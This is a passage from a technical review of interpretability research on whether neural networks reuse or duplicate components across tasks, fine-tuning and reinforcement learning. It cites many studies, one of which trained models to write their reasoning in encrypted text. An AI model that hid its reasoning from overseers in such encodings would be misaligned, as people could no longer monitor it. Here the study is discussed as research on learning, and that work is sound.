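Results are more mixed for tasks that involve weighing evidence. Li and colleagues studied Pythia-410M, an open model with as many layers and heads as GPT-2 Medium. Heads selected on strings of symbols also mattered for judgements about written reports, but they did not transfer equally well between different arrangements of the same symbols. The researchers selected eight heads for each of four arrangements (all symbols of one kind first, all of the other kind first, alternating, and shuffled) and tested them on the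 other three. Transfer scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A score of 1 means that replacing the heads' activity fully reproduced the effect of changing the counts, and a negative score means that the result was further off than with no replacement. Changing the wording of the question had much less influence, with scores from 0.70 to 0.96. The heads involved therefore depended on how the symbols were laid out, even though the counting rule was the same in every arrangement.

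### Shared motifs in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and applies the same weights at every step. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained such networks on up to 15 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with people and animals. In the task MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, remembers it after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it must respond in the opposite direction. All the tasks use the same stimulus inputs and outputs, and a separate rule input identifies the current task.

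The state of a recurrent network is the list of its units' activities at one moment. A fixed point is a state that stays the same as long as the input does. To remember a direction, the trained networks formed a ring of fixed points, with each position on the ring standing for one direction. The stimulus moves the state towards the ring, and the state then stays at the position for that direction until the response. Driscoll and colleagues call a pattern that carries out one computation, such as this ring, a dynamical motif.

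To find out whether two tasks use the same ring, they changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's in 20 small steps and located the fixed points at each step. In networks trained on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring shifted smoothly and never broke up, so they count it as one shared ring. This test can confirm sharing but cannot rule it out, because even if the ring breaks up along the straight path between two rule inputs, a different path might still connect the two versions.

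In networks trained on 15 tasks, groups of units became active together in periods that required similar computations, whichever task was running. Silencing one group impaired performance on the tasks that needed its motif and left most others intact. For example, without the group for delayed responses, the networks still took in the stimulus almost normally but could no longer turn the memory into a response. Similar groupings appeared across 48 combinations of architecture and training settings. In networks whose units could take negative values, the motifs existed but did not line up with particular units, so silencing groups of units would not have revealed them.

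Whether tasks shared a motif depended on the computation they required. Tasks that sorted directions into two categories used the same decision boundary, while two tasks that required comparing a pair of stimuli each used their own motif. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so limited space was not the reason for sharing.

Driscoll and colleagues then tested whether an existing motif makes a new task faster to learn. They trained 256-unit networks on other tasks, froze all the weights, and then trained only the rule input for MemoryAnti, which is 256 numbers. Pretraining on just two tasks, one that required opposite responses and one that required remembering a direction, worked about as well as pretraining on all 14 others. When pretraining had included no opposite-response task, learning was much slower and varied between networks. Those networks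 still reused the memory ring, but they had to form a new motif for the opposite response, and did so even though only the rule input could change.

In this experiment, the network's history is known and the new task uses two motifs from different old tasks, so it is a clear case of recombination. However, because the recurrent weights were frozen, the network had few alternatives to reuse. The result shows that reuse is enough to learn the task quickly, but not that the network would have relied on it if all the weights had been trainable. For the two tasks with their own motifs, training only the rule input gave worse results than training the whole network.

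Shared motifs do not automatically let a network carry out new combinations. *Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference* (Bakermans, Tano and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary recurrent network on tasks that each consisted of three operations in sequence, such as moving every number in a list along by two places. A label told the network which task to perform. It did well on the sequences from training but poorly on new sequences of the same operations without further training. The paper's own model has a separate module for each operation and a second network that selects among them, and it found the right sequence from a single example without changing any weights. The ordinary network had not been trained on the new labels, so its failure is weak evidence about its components. A network still needs a way to connect a new task to its existing components, and in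 an ordinary network that usually takes further training.

Forming a new motif can disrupt training in ways that reusing one can avoid. As the weights change gradually, a new fixed point usually appears through a bifurcation, a sudden change in the kind of behaviour the network can show. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) derives how gradient descent behaves near a bifurcation. Under the conditions of its theorem, small weight changes have greatly amplified effects on the network's state, but only along one or two directions. Parts of the training objective that benefit from movement in those directions improve abruptly, while others stall or get worse. In a network learning two kinds of dynamics together, the theory correctly predicted which would improve and which would get worse near isolated bifurcations. A network that already has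 the required fixed points can skip this stage, although adapting an old motif may also involve a bifurcation if the change is large enough.

### Separate weights for one function

Csordás and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the double-addition networks described earlier, which formed two adders for two pairs of numbers with separate inputs and outputs. Two adders would let a recurrent network compute both sums at once, which might explain the duplication. To remove that advantage, the researchers also trained a recurrent network that received only one pair at a time. When they used their on/off switches to remove the weights needed for the first pair, the network scored 4% on that pair and 96% on the second. A feedforward network, in which each layer runs only once, also received one pair at a time and scored 20% and 94%, so its two adders were slightly less separate.

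Networks that added and multiplied through the same inputs and outputs shared more weights than networks that added two pairs of numbers through separate ones, although adding and multiplying are different functions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have difficulty with routing, which means moving information to where a component can use it. If a network has formed an adder for a and b, that adder takes each digit in a particular code. To add c and d with it, the network must bring them to the same place in the same code. A layer's weights move and transform information at the same time, so the network would have to learn weights that do both correctly. Learning a second adder may be easier.

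Csordás and colleagues also trained a feedforward network on several tasks in sequence, their most direct test of what happens when a component already exists. Each task used the same images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. The network could therefore learn a new first layer to undo the scrambling and reuse all later layers unchanged. After each task, the researchers froze the weights it used and reset the first layer and all unused weights to random values. As long as unused weights were available, the network reused few of the old ones. It began to share weights between tasks only when a layer had no unused weights left, starting with the output layer, which was the smallest.

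This counts against a general preference for reuse, but the set-up made reusing the old layers unlikely. Until the new first layer had learned to unscramble the pixels, the old layers received meaningless input, so the full pathway through them had no initial advantage. They were also frozen, so they could not adapt. When the researchers set the switches to favour old weights at the start, with a probability of about 0.88 compared with 0.27 for unused weights, the later layers shared a great deal. A shared solution was therefore possible, but training did not find it without this help.

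Networks can even form separate weights for different combinations of familiar parts. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They then searched for the weights needed for a subset of the commands in which "jump" appeared only alone and "twice" only with other actions. This subset contains enough information to work out every rule, but the weights it required were not enough for commands that combined "jump" with other words. In one network, the search had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. A network that had learned a single rule for "twice" should have been able to apply that rule to jumping with the remaining weights.

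In image networks, the same method found both shared and separate weights. Removing the weights needed only for recognizing airplanes sharply reduced accuracy on airplanes and had little effect on other classes. The network then mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which often appear against the same blue background, so it probably still had the features that these classes share.

### Facts that a transformer stores twice

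Transformers face an additional obstacle because information passes through their layers in a fixed order. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model has to look up Bob's mother, Alice, and then look up Alice's boss. If it stores Alice's boss in layer 5 and Bob's mother in layer 20, it identifies Alice 15 layers too late to look up her boss. The same early copy is in the right place for the question "Who is Alice's boss's mother?", because there the model looks up Alice's boss first. A fact that may be needed in either step therefore has to be stored twice, once in the early layers and once in the late ones.

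Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, worked out how much information each possible solution requires. Suppose there are 10,000 people and each has 17 relations, such as mother and boss, to other people. Naming one person out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits. Earlier work had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits per weight, which gives the following requirements:

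| What the network stores | Bits | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Each fact twice | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| The answer to every two-step question | 38.4 million | 19.2 million |

In a transformer, unlike in a programming language, the second copy takes up as much room as the first.

Johnston and colleagues tested which solution transformers learn by training models with 250,000 to 15 million weights on questions about up to 250,000 invented people. They estimated, under each of the three assumptions, how many bits each model had stored. The results fit the limit of 2 bits per weight reasonably well only when the researchers assumed two copies of every fact. The limit is uncertain, since their models reached only about 1.6 bits per weight on single-step questions.

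In a second test, the researchers left some facts out of all the two-step questions but kept them in the single-step ones. A model with one copy of each fact could still use these facts as steps, but in a model with two, the copy needed for that position would never have learned them. In every case, the models' successes and failures fit the two-copy explanation. But the researchers could not find the intermediate name, Alice in the example, in the models' activations, so the evidence for two separate lookups remains indirect.

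When the models wrote out the intermediate name before answering, a technique known as chain of thought, they appeared to store each fact only once and did better on new questions. Writing the name returns it to the input, so the model can start again from its first layer and use the same stored facts.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes two ways to build a transformer that follows a chain of k steps without writing any of them out. Both need more storage as k grows. The first places a complete table of facts in each of k layers, so the table is stored k times. In the second, each person's initial representation contains everything reachable from them in k steps. With 17 relations, that is 289 answers per person for two steps and 4,913 for three. Both designs are for hand-built networks, and trained networks may find other solutions.

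Storing two facts in the right layer order does not always enable a model to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) argues that about half of all fact pairs would be in the right order by chance, so if order were the only obstacle, models should answer about half of the two-step questions. When the study forced a model to store the first fact of each pair in earlier layers than the second, the model still failed to combine newly learned, invented facts. One possible reason is that the early layers represent Alice as an answer in a form that the later layers cannot use to start another lookup.

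### Looped networks

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in as its input. If the first pass looks up Bob and produces "Alice", the second pass can look up Alice in the same stored facts, so one copy can serve both steps. Looped and ordinary transformers with equal numbers of weights can memorise about the same amount, so looping lets the network reuse what it has stored but does not increase how much it can store.

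Ordinary transformers also tend to retrieve facts late. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained models on invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people and measured how well a person's details could be read from the activations at each depth. The looped models reached half their final score after 23 to 65% of their total depth. Ordinary models with the same total number of layers did so only after 81 to 99%, which leaves few layers for a second lookup. When the looped models were trained to give the answer after every pass rather than only the last, nearly all the information was readable after the first pass.

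Massoli and colleagues also examined a looped network that answers multi-step questions by running a block of four layers six times. Each question gives a starting point and a list of relations. Although training rewarded only the final answer, the intermediate results appeared in the activations one after another, in the right order.

To check that the network uses these intermediate results, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that encodes the current result with the corresponding part from another question. The later steps then used the inserted result, and the final answer changed. When the replacement came from a question that had reached the same result through different relations, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. The network thus represents an intermediate result in the same format regardless of which relations led to it, so the next lookup can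 use it directly.

Here the architecture forces the network to reuse weights, so the findings are not evidence that training favors reuse. Looping also may not remove all duplication. Another version of this network reached 80% accuracy on six-step questions after only two passes through its four layers, which means three steps per pass. Its four-layer block may store some facts more than once, or it may work on several parts of a question at once.

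### Conditions for sharing

Sharing requires that a component be available at the point where the network needs it and that its inputs and outputs have the right format. The main cases differ on both counts:

| Case | Available when needed | Common format | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium | Mostly | Yes | Most heads shared |
| Fifteen tasks in recurrent networks | Yes | Yes | Motifs shared |
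| Two additions in a recurrent network | Yes | No | Two adders |
| Scrambled digits in a feedforward network | Yes | Only after a new first layer has formed | Little sharing until layers are full |
| Two-step questions in a transformer | No | Unclear | Facts apparently stored twice |
| Many-step questions in a looped transformer | Yes | Yes | Same weights at every pass |

A network can form duplicate components even when it could reuse one. Recurrent networks can use any of their weights at every time step, but the ones that learned two additions still formed two adders. Driscoll and colleagues' networks were also recurrent, but their tasks had common inputs and outputs. The two studies also differ in the number of tasks and the type of network, among other things, so this is not a controlled comparison. It is consistent with the results for adding and multiplying, where common inputs and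 outputs led to more sharing even between different functions.

Language models meet the format condition more easily than the networks with separate inputs and outputs, because all their tasks use the same vocabulary and every layer reads from and adds to the same running set of activations. Fine-tuning normally keeps both. Conditions therefore favour reuse when a new task needs one lookup or one copying step, but a task that needs the same lookup twice without writing out the intermediate result may require a second copy of the lookup component. Formats can still differ between layers of a model, or between different arrangements of the same symbols, as in Pythia.

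The number of tasks also matters. In the routing experiments of Saxe and colleagues, networks shared reliably only once training covered enough combinations of inputs and outputs. Double addition has two inputs and two outputs, but each pair of numbers always goes to the same output, so nothing in the training data requires a common code. Training the network to also give a + b at the second output and c + d at the first should make sharing more likely. Sharing can still occur with few tasks, since networks trained only on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared their memory ring.

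Spare capacity allows duplication but does not cause it. The network for scrambled digits used new weights until none were left, whereas the enlarged recurrent networks kept sharing despite having plenty of spare units. They probably differed because the recurrent networks' tasks already had a common format, so sharing required no extra learning. A shortage of capacity does not reliably lead to reuse either. Johnston and colleagues found that, with suitable data, very small transformers could get stuck memorising the answer to every two-step question separately. This solution needs the most capacity, and the transformers would have done better by combining facts.

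## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version to tell old components from new ones. The two have the same layers and number of units, so each attention head in one has a counterpart in the other.

### The same circuit with more heads

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind in a full-sized language model, using an entity-tracking task. The prompt lists what is in each of seven boxes, and the model has to name the contents of one of them. Llama-7B, an early model from Meta, got 66% right, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although arithmetic is unrelated to the task.

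The researchers used path patching to find the circuit in Llama-7B. The circuit has 72 heads in four groups. The first three groups pass along the correct box's position in the list, and the last group uses that position to look up the object. They then ran the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone |
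|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero. In the arithmetic models, the original circuit alone does better than the full Llama-7B, so fine-tuning improved it. But that improvement accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained, and the other 9 or 10 depend on heads outside the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72.

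The paper's title emphasizes the improvement of the old circuit, but one of its conclusions is that fine-tuning also inserts additional components. These components, about a hundred heads, already existed in Llama-7B, since fine-tuning adds no heads. If they had other functions there, the model reused old parts for another task, but they are closer to new components if they were idle.

In another experiment, copying activations from the circuit in the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B made Llama-7B more accurate. Since Llama-7B could use the improved activations, it must encode positions in much the same way as the fine-tuned models.

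### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count particular letters in a string, nearly always the a's. Fine-tuning then taught it to count the b's. The researchers could arrange the fine-tuning data so that every string had exactly one more b than a, which let the model use the shortcut of counting the a's as before and adding one.

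In fine-tuning, models that had hardly practised counting b's in pretraining learned to count the a's and add one. This shortcut failed on strings where the number of b's was not one more than the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper. If f(x) is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper, here "add one". A simple classifier trained on the activations could still recover the number of a's. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's.

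This is clear evidence of reuse, but the reuse was harmful because the task required a b-counter. Models trained more on counting b's avoided the shortcut, as long as it failed on some of the fine-tuning examples.

The researchers also retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task to see how fast the old ability returned. A model with a wrapper took about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again. A model that had only ever learned to count b's took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate. Models that had trained a lot on b's recovered within 1,000 steps.

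A test on more realistic models gave a similar but less clear-cut result. Small language models learned to write children's stories, and fine-tuning then discouraged plot twists. Under most of the fine-tuning procedures tried, the models kept writing some twists, so their quick recovery when retrained is not surprising. But two models had dropped to twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, these two wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control.

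Whether fine-tuning produces a wrapper also depends on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues used rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, as is common in practice. At the higher rate, and with no shortcut in the data, the models changed which letters they attended to. A short run at a low learning rate would therefore tend to produce wrappers even in a network that could form a b-counter with more training.

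### Reading a fine-tuned model with an old dictionary

These studies followed one circuit or one ability at a time. Sparse autoencoders allow a broader comparison. A language model represents more features than it has units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

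z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z contains the strength of every feature in the dictionary, and TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to represent a recognisable concept, such as Python code.

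If fine-tuning replaced a model's features, a dictionary trained on the base model should fail on the fine-tuned one. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the activations in a middle layer of Mistral-7B's chat version with a dictionary's reconstructions of them. The model's normal prediction loss was 1.70, and setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37. The base model's dictionary kept the loss almost as low as one trained on the chat model itself, although the base dictionary needed more active features. Transfer also worked on a small Qwen model. It failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning, and on the fewer than 1% of activations that were extremely large.

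*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of base and chat models, at three depths each. Its dictionaries had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. Moving from ordinary text to conversations within the base model raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%. Moving to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, so more of the loss came from the change of text than from fine-tuning. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, even though they were trained on only a quarter as much text.

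A base dictionary might transfer only because fine-tuning hardly moved the activations. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked only at words where the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of the total, depending on depth. On those words, the squared reconstruction error was still only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The sets of active features differed more, with an intersection over union of 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a value of 0.25 means they share 40. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes the
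 contexts in which old features are active, and call this feature drift. In one model, they also found old features that responded to harmful requests only after fine-tuning, and showed by intervention that these features influence whether the model refuses.

Low overlap has another possible explanation. Suppose fine-tuning creates a new direction halfway between two old ones that are at right angles. The base dictionary has no entry for it, but can represent it exactly by activating both old features at 0.71 times its strength. The result would look like drift. A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can approximate many directions it does not contain. So successful transfer is good evidence that most old directions survive, but weaker evidence that there are few new ones.

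Models can also learn similar features without inheriting them. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map with an offset between the activations of language models of different sizes, then used it to move dictionaries from one model to the other. They found that small and large models learn very similar representation spaces. But a dictionary trained on a base model works on its chat version without a fitted map. Separately trained models would not be expected to use the same coordinates, so the match between base and chat models more likely comes from the weights they share.

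### An old direction with a new effect

A dictionary can show that a fine-tuned model still has its old features, but not that a new behaviour depends on them. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested for this dependence in backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The model studied was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. It backtracks in fewer than 2% of its sentences, but earlier work attributes a substantial part of reasoning models' accuracy advantage to backtracking.

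The reasoning model first wrote solutions to 300 problems, and another model, GPT-4o, marked the sentences that backtrack. Both the base model and the reasoning model then read these same texts while the researchers recorded their activations at layer 10 of 32. For each model, they computed a direction

v = (mean activation shortly before backtracking) − (mean activation overall).

"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the backtracking, usually at the start of the previous sentence. Directions from this window worked better than those from the backtracking itself. Finally, the researchers added each direction to each model's activations while the model wrote new solutions.

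| | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Direction from the reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

In the reasoning model, the direction from the base model worked about as well as the model's own. The two have a cosine of about 0.74, so they are closely related but not identical. (Since 0.74² is 0.55, nearly half of the squared length of either one lies outside the other.)

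Fine-tuning most likely added new connections to backtracking from a feature the base model already had. A direction computed only from the base model's activations induces backtracking in the reasoning model, which would be unexpected if fine-tuning had built the whole mechanism from nothing. Pushing the base model along this direction did not make it backtrack, and neither did using the reasoning model's own direction, so fine-tuning probably did more than elicit a finished mechanism. Ward and colleagues suspect that the feature represents some more abstract concept, which the two models use differently.

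Several controls support this. The researchers tried five other changes to the reasoning model's activations: adding the overall mean, adding random noise, amplifying the existing activations, and adding directions associated with deduction or with setting up the problem. All five had a weaker effect, though noise alone noticeably increased the number of "Waits". The layer 10 direction does not point towards words like "wait" in the model's output vocabulary, which suggests that it doesn't work simply by making those words more probable. Directions from later layers do point towards such words, but they were less effective.

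The researchers used a rough measure of backtracking, the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences this measure picked out as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the strongest steering tested. The researchers' own reading gave a higher figure, about 83%. Some of the increase at high strengths may therefore be extra "Waits" without a change of approach.

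The base model may also fail to respond because it has the connections but needs a second signal, such as a sign that it is reasoning through a problem in the first person. The direction is active in many places where no backtracking follows and absent in some where it does, so Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that work together. They studied a single reasoning model and present the result as an existence proof. Researchers could test for new connections more directly by finding the weights in the reasoning model that read this direction, returning them to their base values and checking whether backtracking stops.

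### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Backtracking shows how old and new parts can combine in one behaviour. For a whole ability, such as solving chess puzzles, it is harder to trace every part, and researchers often measure how much the model had to learn instead. Donoway and colleagues define the excess description length of a fine-tuning run with n examples as

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and its loss falls from 1 bit per answer to 0.1. If the loss stays at 1 bit for the first ten examples and then drops to 0.1, the EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If it falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, it exceeds its final value by 0.45 bits on average, and the EDL is about 450 bits. The model in the first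 case probably had the ability already, even though the initial and final losses are the same in both cases.

*Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, applies this measure to language models of several families and sizes, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example was often enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

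Another approach counts how many weights need training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As with other small updates, this could partly reflect the size of the network. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a control for this. It divides the score from training a random fraction of the weights by the score from training all of them, then compares this ratio with the ratio for similar-sized models believed to lack the behaviour. If the ratio is 0.8 for the model under study and 0.2 for the controls, network size cannot be the whole explanation.

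Chess experiments provide evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Donoway and others in which small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned language models of 28 million and 125 million weights on between 1,000 and a million chess examples. The models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems accurately, and they made fewer things up with more examples.

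A model can score well on chess puzzles without understanding chess. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a model with 25 million weights that can only solve chess puzzles. KinGPT beat recent open language models trained on chess on a large sample of beginner-level puzzles, and the paper attributes this to pattern matching. Whether a model understands chess hardly matters to the question of reuse, because a newly learned set of patterns is still a new component. KinGPT had no general language skills to reuse, so a network of this size can learn to solve simple puzzles without them.

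Marks and colleagues contrast the chess result with a study suggesting that fine-tuning teaches little. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) fine-tuned and prompted up to ten models to write out their reasoning in text encrypted with 28 schemes, and measured their accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy could fall sharply with less familiar schemes. It was related to how common a scheme was in pretraining data, and improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data.

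The two results are compatible. The chess models were small and had probably seen little that would help with hard puzzles, so they had to learn most of the ability during training. In the encryption study, models had to do familiar mathematics in an unfamiliar form. The study showed that models learn this slowly, but it did not show that they are unable to learn it.

The encryption result also poses a problem for the reuse hypothesis. The models could accurately translate the encrypted text into English and could solve mathematics problems in plain language, yet fine-tuning did not readily combine these skills. A network can evidently have the components it needs and still be slow to connect them, as in the two-step questions about Bob's mother's boss. Slow learning here is evidence that new abilities are hard to form, but it does not support the idea that recombining old ones is easy.

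### Counting new features

Counting old and new features directly would be more informative than any of these measures, but it requires a way to match features between two models. Training a separate autoencoder on each model and comparing the results is unreliable, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts learn many different features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has a single strength for a given piece of text, but a separate direction for reconstructing each model's activations.

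*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sorts the features by comparing the lengths of those directions:

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖).

A feature with R near 1 exists only in the base model, one near 0.5 is shared, and one near 0 exists only in the fine-tuned model. For example, if the lengths are 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned model, R is 0.1, and the feature looks new.

Crosscoders can overcount or undercount the features exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, that standard crosscoders are biased towards shared features. This bias is expected because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models while using only one place in the dictionary. The paper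 reserves part of the dictionary for each model and finds features exclusive to Qwen and to Llama. But those two models were trained separately, and the researchers choose what share of the dictionary to reserve, 5% in one version, so the method finds examples of exclusive features without establishing how many there are.

Crosscoders also count features but not connections. The backtracking direction exists in both Llama-3.1-8B and its reasoning version, so a crosscoder could correctly list it as shared and still miss what fine-tuning changed.

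Marks and colleagues raise a further bias, that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and pretraining forms features that help predict such texts. A feature formed during reinforcement learning may track something people have no ready name for.

Suppose a fine-tuned model relies on 60 old features and 40 new ones, and researchers can identify 90% of the old ones but only 30% of the new. They will find 54 old features and 12 new ones, and conclude that 82% of the features are reused when the true figure is 60%.

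The choice of method can add to this bias. Galichin and colleagues described chat models using dictionaries that contain only base-model features, and Ward and colleagues started from a direction they could compute in the base model. Neither approach could have found a feature that exists only after fine-tuning. To estimate the error, researchers could fine-tune a model on a task that needs a feature absent from pretraining, and measure how often their tools find it. If they also knew the detection rate for old features, they could correct both counts by dividing each by its rate. In the example, 54/0.9 gives the original 60 old features, and 12/0.3 gives the original 40 new ones.

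## Selection, composition and new skills in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model only on solutions that the model writes itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning can use solutions that the model would never have written. This restriction favours familiar behaviour, and its effect adds to that of any bias in the network or in gradient descent.

### The policy gradient

Suppose a model answers a problem, and a checker gives each answer y a reward R(y) of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, the average reward is J = Σ π(y) R(y). Its slope with respect to the weights is

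∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable. The formula, known as the policy gradient, multiplies that direction by the answer's reward and by how often the model already gives the answer. A model can write too many answers to sum over, so training samples a few for each problem and averages over those.

GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem. It makes answers that score above the average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If all the samples are wrong, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

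*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) compares a solution that a model finds once in five attempts with one that it finds once in 100,000. With 8 samples per problem, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 83% for the common solution and 0.008% for the rare one. In 1,000 training steps with 32 problems each, the model writes 256,000 answers. About 51,000 of them would earn a reward at the common solution's success rate, compared with two or three at the rare one's.

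More samples would not remove the bias, because π(y) is part of the formula. Say there are three possible answers: a familiar method that is right and has a probability of 20%, an unfamiliar method that is also right and has a probability of 0.001%, and a wrong answer that takes up the rest. The model gives each answer a score and converts the scores to probabilities in the standard way (a softmax). The slope of J with respect to the score of answer i is then

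π_i (R_i − J).

This slope is 0.16 for the familiar method and 0.000008 for the unfamiliar one. As the familiar method becomes more probable, J approaches 1 and both slopes shrink towards zero, much as an old feature removes the error that would have trained a competing one. By the time the familiar method reaches 99%, the unfamiliar one is about a quarter as probable as it was at the start, even though it is always right. A supervised example of the unfamiliar method would raise its score at a rate of 1 − π_i, which is almost 1.

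This bias applies to behaviour, not directly to components. A model may reach an unfamiliar solution entirely by using old components in a new order, and it may produce a familiar solution more reliably because training has formed a new component. A rare combination of steps can also become common without ever being rewarded as a whole. If a solution has three steps and the model gets each one right 2% of the time, it solves the problem once in 125,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 60%, the model succeeds in 22% of attempts.

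### Learning from random weights

Reinforcement learning can also form every component itself. Networks that learned Atari video games or Go from random weights had no components to reuse at the start. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such networks often found new strategies and played better than people.

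Game-playing programs could learn without pretraining because random play still earns rewards. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, and when a program plays against itself, one side wins even if every move is random. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary that may have 100,000 entries. If it picked at random, it would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average. Pretraining makes the first rewards possible, so the first solutions that reinforcement learning strengthens have to come from what the model learned in pretraining. It doesn't follow that the network still uses those solutions at the end of training.

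Game-playing systems can also reuse skills. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) describes a system that learns simple skills and then trains a function to combine them. In a game like Pac-Man, it would combine collecting food with avoiding ghosts. Training the combining function was faster than learning the whole task from scratch. Because the designers built reuse into this system, the result shows that reuse saves time, but not that an ordinary network would reuse skills without being designed to.

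### Selecting solutions the model already has

If reinforcement learning only selects among existing solutions, the base model should find the same solutions with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and made similar comparisons for programming and questions about images.

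The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

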